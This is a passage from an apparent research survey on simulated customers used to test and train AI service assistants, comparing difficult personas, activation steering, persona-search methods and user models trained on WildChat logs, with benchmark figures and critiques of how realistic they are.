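|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unavailable services | Adds three requests that the tools can't fulfil | 13% | 11% | Rereads tool descriptions or invents results |
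| Goes off on tangents | Adds remarks on other subjects and complains if the assistant ignores them | 31% | 28% | Never makes the necessary booking or tool call |
| Loses patience | Grows more likely to get angry with each failure or delay, then stays cynical | 8% | 13% | Apologises instead of working |
| Sends incomplete messages | Shortens messages drastically or cuts them off | 24% | 11% | Invents names for tool inputs (on MultiWOZ) |

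Weak assistants account for much of this. GPT-4.1-mini's success on τ-bench fell from 45.5% to 39.5% with tangents but hardly changed with impatience or incomplete messages. Combining impatience and tangents lowered it to 33.8%. Every assistant also had a limit of 30 steps, so each apology or reply to a tangent left fewer steps for the task. Real service chats may have no such limit.

More capable assistants cope better with these behaviours. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with the same four behaviours. On retail tasks, none of them lowered its score, and three raised it by 4 to 6 points. Tangents still lowered its telecom score by 14 points.

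### Impatience and confusion as traits

When a prompt tells a simulated user to act as a difficult customer, the behaviour often fades during the conversation. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), people compared the first and last four user messages of ten-turn conversations. The trait had faded in 94.3% of the conversations that relied on a prompt to produce it.

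Like Jeong and colleagues with the role vector, He and colleagues instead steer the model's activations. They built one vector for each of four traits (impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence) from four pairs of replies that differed only in the strength of the trait. With steering, the trait held steady in 24.8% of conversations and grew stronger in 52.4%. They count both as successes, but a real customer may calm down once the assistant starts to help, whereas steering pushes the model toward impatience whatever the assistant does.

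They then used a steered Llama-3.1-8B as the customer in τ-bench. These are the relative falls in success:

| Assistant | Airline, average of four traits | Retail, average of four traits | Retail, confusion | Retail, impatience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 39.6% | 44.1% | 62.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.7% | 30.0% | 45.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 28.1% | 34.2% | 25.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.2% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

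A conversation can fail because of the simulated user's behaviour as well as the assistant's mistakes. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer wants to move five business-class reservations to economy. His instruction says that he is angry but willing to cooperate. The steered customer gives his user ID and adds that it's "the only thing I'm cooperating with right now". The assistant puts the wrong cabin in its tool call, but the customer also ends the conversation when the assistant's last message has confirmed a change to only one reservation.

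Xie and colleagues found that the simulated user made a task-critical error in 244 of 872 conversations with these steered customers (28.0%). Errors at that rate can produce much of the fall in measured success by themselves. The audit in the τ²-bench paper found critical errors in 12% of ordinary retail conversations. If steering raised the share of conversations spoiled by such errors from 12% to 28%, an equally good assistant's measured success would fall by 18% ($0.72/0.88\approx0.82$), close to the average fall of 16.5% across all the assistants and domains that He and colleagues tested. An unsteered Llama probably spoils more than 12% of conversations, so steering probably added fewer errors than this calculation assumes, and user errors alone can't easily account for the difference between GPT-5 and GLM-4.5. Even so, the falls in the table overstate how badly these assistants handle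 an impatient customer who still wants the task done.

### Evolving personas toward human behaviour

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) presents a system that searches for difficult behaviours instead of having people choose them by hand. A language model repeatedly edits a short Python program that writes ten personas for any task. The system scores each version of the program on how human its simulated users look and how well they cover the range of human behaviour. Both scores use 19 measurements of the user's messages, such as length, politeness and how much identifying information comes early. For the customer-service tasks, the system compares the simulated users with the role-playing participants in the 495 conversations from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*.

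The search turned vague labels such as "terse" into specific instructions, such as leaving order numbers out of the opening message or answering only one requested item at a time. On retail tasks, coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, close to the 0.61 for groups of real participants. Sixteen people then read 87 conversations without knowing whether the user was human or simulated. They judged the user to be human in 80.4% of readings with evolved personas, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the ordinary simulator.

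Starting the search from purely polite, patient and forthcoming personas gave similar results, so the difficult behaviour came from the human data and not from the personas the designers started with. This is the most convincing evidence here for realistic variety. But coverage doesn't measure how common each behaviour is, because one persona close to a large group of people satisfies the measure as well as ten would.

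The paper also tested whether training on this variety produces a better assistant. One copy of an assistant learned from conversations with ordinary simulated users, and another from a mixture that included evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the copy trained on the mixture succeeded more often (36.4% against 29.5%) and took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% against 18.6%).

The paper reports the first result as a 23% improvement, which is a relative figure. With about 120 chats per assistant, two equally good assistants would differ by 7 points or more about a quarter of the time. Only 36 people held all the chats, which adds to the uncertainty. Comparing chats about the same task gives a larger advantage (an odds ratio of 2.06). During the chats, participants also saw cards with a language model's suggestions for what to do next, so a model partly directed even the human customers.

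### Searching for a persona that breaks the assistant

Xie and colleagues' October 2026 system, TIPER, searches for difficulty rather than realism. It looks for a single persona that causes trouble throughout a domain, whereas StressSim fits a separate strategy to each task. The persona can't mention particular orders or dates.

A model reads the current persona and some of its conversations, picks a behaviour that might expose a weakness, and rewrites the persona to include it. The system discards unclear proposals and near-copies, then runs the new persona and keeps it only if the assistant does worse and the simulated user's own mistakes cause few of the failures. It keeps several personas if they cause trouble on different tasks. It finally chooses the persona with the lowest average score on a second set of tasks. The published results come from a third set that the search never used.

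GPT-5.4 scored 5.8 to 33.7 points lower with the chosen persona in all 12 settings. In customer service, its score fell from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecom, from 86.7% to 76.7% in airline and from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail. On these benchmarks, the personas mostly gave little information and made one request or took one step at a time. The assistant often trusted something the user had said without checking it. People reviewed 150 of the failures, judged the task still valid in 148 and identified an assistant error in 143.

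These weaknesses are real, but their size depends heavily on which model plays the persona. Xie and colleagues found that the same telecom persona lowered the assistant's score by 25.3 points when played by GPT-5.4, which was also the simulated user in the search, but by only 4.3 points when played by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 4.9 when played by Claude Sonnet 5. The written persona therefore explains only part of the difficulty, and the rest comes from how GPT-5.4 plays it.

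### How common difficult customers are

None of these methods shows a developer how much a low score with an invented customer matters. An assistant that fails half the time with angry, rambling customers may be fine for a shop where hardly anyone is angry or rambles. The test measures robustness, but the shop wants to know how the assistant will perform with its actual customers.

The objection is fair, because the researchers mostly chose their difficult behaviours without measuring how common they are. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how common their personas are among real users. According to He and colleagues, their four traits capture the main ways in which service conversations go wrong. But when they looked for examples in two collections of real support conversations, they found so few that they had to duplicate some and have GPT-5 write variations of others.

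*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 1,000 WildChat conversations and found that 22.6% had a user who was not "ideal". The most common fault was leaving out necessary details, followed by giving too much information and then by referring to things that don't exist. Impatience was comparatively rare. These frequencies were observed in real conversations, though with chatbot users rather than a shop's customers.

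RUT-Bench, a June 2026 benchmark, has seven versions of each of its 234 tasks, one with an ideal user and six with users who each show a different fault. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 44.0% of tasks with ideal users, 37.2% with impatient users and 24.8% with users who left out details. The last figure may understate GPT-5.4's ability, because the user's messages are written in advance, fewer than two per task on average, so an assistant that sensibly asks for a missing detail may never get an answer.

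Knowing the frequencies lets a developer turn such scores into an estimate of performance in service. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of customers and the assistant succeeds with a share $p_i$ of them, its expected success rate is

$$S=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Suppose Nora's shop tests two assistants with a patient and an impatient version of Nora:

| | Patient Nora | Impatient Nora | Average, equal weights | Average if 10% are impatient |
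|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 50% | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| Assistant B | 76% | 64% | 70.0% | 74.8% |

If patient and impatient customers are weighted equally, B looks better by 5 points. If one customer in ten is impatient, A is better by about 2. The two tie when the impatient share $w$ satisfies $4(1-w)=14w$, or $w\approx22\%$, so the shop only needs to know whether its own share is above or below 22%. If it reads 400 real chats and finds 40 impatient customers, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%, and it should choose A.

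The ranking in Yang and colleagues' own figures also depends on how common faulty users are. Their overall score gives all seven versions equal weight, so faulty users make up six-sevenths of the test. GPT-5.4 comes first with 37.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 36.4%. If only 22.6% of users have a fault, spread evenly over the six kinds, Claude leads by 42.6% to 42.3%. Claude's lead is too small to mean anything, but GPT-5.4's was also small, and it existed only because the benchmark made faulty users far more common than they were in the chats.

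Weighting corrects the mix of customers but not how they behave. If impatient Nora is much ruder than the impatient customers in the shop's records, A's 50% and the weighted average are both wrong. Impatient customers may also have harder problems, in which case the shop needs a weight for each combination of task and conduct.

The share of impatient customers can also depend on the assistant. If A is slow and makes 25% of customers impatient, while B makes only 10% impatient, A's expected success falls to 72.5% and B becomes the better choice. To account for this, the shop needs simulated customers who lose patience in response to what the assistant does, as in Shim and colleagues' design, and it has to check how often that happens with each assistant.

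Companies sometimes need more than an average score. Shim and colleagues point out that even a small group of dissatisfied customers can damage a service's reputation, and that a company may want a minimum standard for every type of customer. A bank might refuse to launch an assistant that fails half of its confused customers, even if few customers are confused. The unweighted score for confused customers is the right one for that decision, provided that the simulated customers are confused in the way real ones are.

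## Whether training on real conversations makes better simulated users

Nearly all the simulated users described so far are assistant models prompted to act like customers. A more direct approach is to train a model on messages that real users sent, so that it learns how they open a conversation, answer questions and leave.

### Reversing the roles in chat logs

Developers can train a user model the way they train a chat assistant, except that it learns to predict the user's side of conversations instead of the assistant's. The fullest example is UserLM, presented in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Its developers took 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 of them. Of the remaining 384,336, they used 343,951 for training. They divided the data by user, so the test conversations came from people who were not in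 the training data.

GPT-4o then read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, leaving out the details. One summary, for example, says only that the user wants recommendations of places to see in Algeria. Let $z$ be the summary, $u_t$ the user's message in exchange $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ the conversation before it. For a conversation of $T$ exchanges, training adjusts the model to reduce

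$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\log p(u_t\mid h_{t-1},z)$$

where $u_{T+1}$ is a special marker that ends the conversation. The model therefore learns to write the opening message from the summary alone, to write each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when a user would stop.

The developers kept the summaries vague because the model would mostly repeat a complete summary, and nobody could direct it toward a particular task without one. They also started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. Starting from the assistant version produced less human-sounding messages.

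The table compares UserLM with two assistant models that the developers prompted to act as users. All figures are out of 100, and higher is better except in the second row.

| Test | People | UserLM | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the wording of opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Copies words from the summary | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Ends the conversation where the person did | | 63.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 |
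| Passes as human to an AI-text detector | 90.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Stays in the user's role | | 94.0 | 38.9 | 80.2 |
| Sticks to its request when offered something else | | 94.7 | 71.0 | 88.7 |

UserLM is clearly better at writing like a chatbot user and at ending conversations at the right time. The result for staying in role is harder to interpret. In that test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer, and the simulated user fails if it picks an option. Some real people would guess too, so without a human score for comparison, it's unclear whether 94.0 is closer to their behaviour than 80.2.

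*Flipping the Dialogue* also reports that better assistants make worse simulated users, but its results are mixed. GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at staying in role and sticking to its request, but better on three of the six tests. The larger of two Llama assistants also beat the smaller one on three of six. These results support only the weaker claim that a more capable assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user, and the later comparison of 31 simulated users with people on τ-bench came to much the same conclusion. UserLM did improve with size, with the 8-billion-parameter version beating the 1-billion-parameter one on all six tests.

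### A lower score with UserLM

The developers then used UserLM and the prompted models to simulate users in conversations with GPT-4o about 65 maths and programming tasks, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. *Flipping the Dialogue* presents the lower figure as a more realistic estimate of how well GPT-4o would do with people.

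The results for the two kinds of task suggest another explanation:

| | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: necessary facts revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Maths: success | 85% | 46% |
| Programming: facts revealed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Programming: success | 70% | 63% |

UserLM left out nearly a quarter of the facts in the maths problems. Every fact was necessary, and no assistant can reliably solve a word problem with a number missing. By these figures, maths made up about a third of the tasks but caused roughly 70% of the overall fall. UserLM also added demands that weren't in the task, such as a name for a function, in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

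The setup also influenced UserLM's behaviour. The developers discarded any message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem. They also prevented the model from ending the conversation, so the test left out one of its main strengths, the ability to choose when to stop. People do forget details and add demands, but none attempted these tasks, so nothing shows that they would do either as often as UserLM did.

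The vague summaries may explain both faults. During training, the model is told only that someone wants help with a maths problem, yet it has to produce a message containing particular numbers, so it learns to make up plausible details. This works well for generating varied chats, but Nora has one correct postcode and a fixed choice of lamp. A model trained this way might give her a different postcode or have her return a toaster as well.

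### Profiles taken from real conversations

Developers can also use real conversations without training a new model, by extracting a description of each user and adding it to a prompt. *SimulatorArena* did this with 909 conversations in which 107 people asked nine assistants for maths tutoring or help with a document. GPT-4o extracted what each user knew or preferred, how they wrote and how they interacted. These profiles cut the average length of simulated students' messages from 89.5 words to 23.5, closer to the 15.5 that people averaged.

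The simulated users' conversations also led to ratings of the assistants that were closer to people's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing. A profile describing only how the student interacts was enough for tutoring, while document writing needed the full profile. As the profiles grew, the simulated users followed the instructions about interaction less well.

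The correlations may be too high, because each profile came from the same conversation as the human rating it helped to predict. If a poor tutor left a student confused, the profile could describe a confused student who often asks for clarification, and the simulated conversation would then go badly too. When *SimulatorArena* used the method to compare 18 assistants, it gave them all the same set of profiles, so the profiles could no longer reveal how well each assistant had done. A fairer test would take the profile from one conversation and predict the same person's rating of a different assistant.

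*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extracted 7,275 user profiles from WildChat. Each profile is a list of commands with quotations from the user's messages. For example, one command is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and its quotation is "hmm i think the older people". The quotations show how strongly to apply each habit, because a model given only the commands could exaggerate them.

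To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues had simulated users repeat 600 real conversations, and a GPT-4o judge decided whether each matched the original on five points. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge already matched 93% of the time without a profile. The average for the other four points, which cover manner and style, rose from about 7% to 33%.

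This improvement is large, but some of it may come from copying. For 530 of the 600 conversations, the profile was partly or wholly based on the conversation the simulated user was supposed to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues deleted the quotations from that conversation but kept the commands derived from it. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) converts conversations into a learned numerical representation and then into commands, which lets it generate new users instead of only reusing recorded ones.

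### Training on the user's state of mind

A model can imitate someone's style and still get their opinion wrong. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns a user's fondness for emojis but misses the point the user would make. To avoid this, they train a model to infer the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating before it writes.

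During training, the model describes one aspect of a reply, such as its stance ("disagrees with the policy"). A second model scores several such descriptions against what the person actually wrote, and reinforcement learning favours the better ones. The model also receives scores for complete replies, but it wouldn't learn which part to fix from those alone, because a reply with the right emotion and the wrong stance could score the same as one with the right stance and the wrong emotion.

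HumanLM's replies matched the main points of real replies better than any alternative, by 16.3% on average in relative terms, across news comments, book reviews, personal advice, political blogs, email and chats with assistants. In a live test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and rated three simulated replies. They rated HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model's.

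The gain was smallest for chats with assistants, the closest of the six tests to customer service, where HumanLM scored 6.08 out of 100, compared with 5.83 for the best alternative and 2.47 for UserLM. The low scores partly reflect how hard it is to predict what one person will say next. UserLM's score shows that a model can write like users in general and still rarely make the point that a particular user made. None of the six tests involved tools or a hidden task specification. HumanLM would have to infer Nora's goal from her profile and the conversation, but in a test her goal must be exactly the one the planner chose.

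### Realism against control

A simulated customer in a test needs to communicate like a person while pursuing a fixed goal with fixed facts. Making its communication more humanlike can make it worse at keeping to them. On τ-bench, agents succeeded less often with UserLM, a HumanLM model and two other models trained to imitate people than with human participants (63.6%). *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* attributes this to weak instruction-following rather than realism, citing the models' low User-Sim Index scores. It also reports that UserLM sometimes opened with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent". UserLM's messages contained an average of 4.8 strings that looked like identifiers, compared with 2.6 in people's. UserLM stayed in role in its developers' test but not always on τ-bench, possibly because τ-bench instructions are much more detailed than the one-sentence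 summaries it was trained on.

Matching the agent's success rate with people wouldn't prove that a simulated user is realistic either, because too much cooperation and too many user errors can cancel out. If the agent succeeds in 75% of sound conversations and the simulated user spoils 15% of all conversations, the measured rate is about 64%, almost exactly the rate with people.

Zhu and colleagues' τ-bench experiment shows how style can interfere with a task. They tested GPT-4.1 as the agent with six user models, first with the original instructions, then with the moods and attitudes removed, and finally with a randomly chosen WildChat profile added. The table gives the agent's average success.

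| Simulated user's instructions | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Original, including mood and attitude | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| Task only | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Task and a real user's profile | 45.1% | 64.9% |

They describe the profiles as a realistic stress test, but two of their three explanations for the failures involve a simulated user who didn't carry out the task. In one airline task, the customer is supposed to cancel two named reservations. With a terse profile, the simulated user wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another, the customer must insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a hesitant profile led the simulated user to accept cancellation the first time. The third explanation involves an error by the agent, which read "GIMME A REFUND PLS" as a request to cancel.

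The prompt encouraged these failures by giving the profile the "HIGHEST priority", though it also told the model to follow the task for content. It needed that emphasis because weaker models went back to polished prose without it. The average falls of 3.2 and 3.5 points are too small to establish an effect, given how much the six user models differed. The largest fall, 15.5 points in retail, came from a model that, according to Zhu and colleagues, ignored the message containing the profile, so the profile can hardly have caused it.

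A low agent score is therefore weak evidence by itself that a simulated user is realistic. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) reports that its trained customer had the most natural wording of the simulated customers it compared and led to the lowest agent score. It treats the low score as evidence that the customer exposes the agent's weaknesses. That may be right, but an unclear or mistaken customer would also lower the score. Similarly, strongly steering a model with a role vector made a simulated student sound more like a user but exaggerated the student's mistakes.

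### What a model good at both would have to show

The two qualities don't necessarily conflict. *ARGUS* (2026) separates them by keeping the goal in an explicit stack, similar to the 2007 agenda, and updating it in a separate step from writing the user's messages. It also compared two ways of selecting training data. Keeping only the user's correct steps generally gave a more faithful simulated user, while keeping whole conversations in which the agent succeeded tended to raise the agent's success rate. A developer who selects conversations by their outcome may therefore get a simulated user that is easier for the agent to serve rather than more faithful.

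Separating the steps isn't enough if the wording can still lose a fact, as with "the reservations as listed". A convincing model would have to pass several tests on the same tool-use conversations:

| What the model has to do | How to test it | A failure in Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the task specification | Check every stated fact and request against it | She invents a postcode or never mentions the lamp |
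| Communicate like people | Compare it with people who had the same task and were not in the training data | She writes a polite paragraph where people write "white" |
| Respond to the assistant's quality | Pair it with a good and a bad assistant | She is equally patient with both |
| Lead to failures for the right reasons | Compare the causes of failure with those in human conversations | The totals match, but the user causes different errors |

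The third test could follow *ConvApparel*, in which Meshi, Balog and colleagues recorded people talking to deliberately good and bad shopping recommenders and asked them how satisfied they were. A simulated user fitted to conversations with the good recommender should become dissatisfied with the bad one, as people did. If it does not, it has learned how conversations usually go rather than how users react.

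Neither UserLM, HumanLM, nor profiles in a prompt have passed all four tests. Training on customer-service logs might help, especially if the training examples included the exact facts each customer knew instead of a vague summary. The developer would then have to check that the model didn't simply recite those facts in its first message.

### Assistants trained against different simulated users

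Simulated users are also used to train assistants, and training with a bad one can give an assistant the wrong habits. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* warned in 2018 that a dialogue system fitted too closely to one simulated user may do badly with another, or with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning, with the same judges giving the rewards, and changed only the simulated user.

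Three of the simulated users were prompted versions of one 14-billion-parameter model. The fourth was the same model after training on WildChat with a method that follows UserLM's. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original assistant, first on WildBench, a set of tasks from real chats, and then with people. The last column gives each assistant's average score from the judges, out of 100, in conversations with another trained user model that none of the assistants had practised with. The original assistant scored 61.1.

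| Simulated user during training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people | Score with a new user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | Not tested | 76.8 |
| Trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 58.1% | 82.8 |

In the human test, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five turns, choosing at every turn between replies from two assistants. The assistant that had practised with plain role-play was no better than the original (95% confidence interval for its share of choices: 46.5% to 54.9%). The one that had practised with the trained user model beat the original, and beat the role-play version in 57.3% of choices.

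The first of these results is a reason to be cautious about simulated scores. The role-play assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 in conversations with the simulated user it trained with, yet people saw no clear improvement. The judges can't fully explain this, because the more successful assistant learned from the same judges.

Making the trained user model larger also helped. An assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version won 56.8% of comparisons on WildBench against one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version. Larger role-play models brought no clear gain, which fits the finding that better assistants aren't reliably better simulated users.

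The advantage over role-play in general is less certain. People compared the trained user model only with the plainest prompt. On WildBench, its lead over role-play with personas was much smaller (58.5% of comparisons), and the test may favour the trained model because WildBench draws on WildChat, the source of that model's data. The trained user model's assistant showed the largest gains in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and no clear gain in maths or programming.

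None of the tasks involved tools, and a person writing a blog post has no hidden specification to follow. A user model that forgets or invents details can still give an assistant useful practice at writing, but a made-up order number would teach a customer-service assistant very little. The nearest evidence for customer service is the small and uncertain gain in the live test from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, but its personas came from prompts fitted to human data, not from a model trained on people's messages. Suh and colleagues name τ-bench as a setting for future work.
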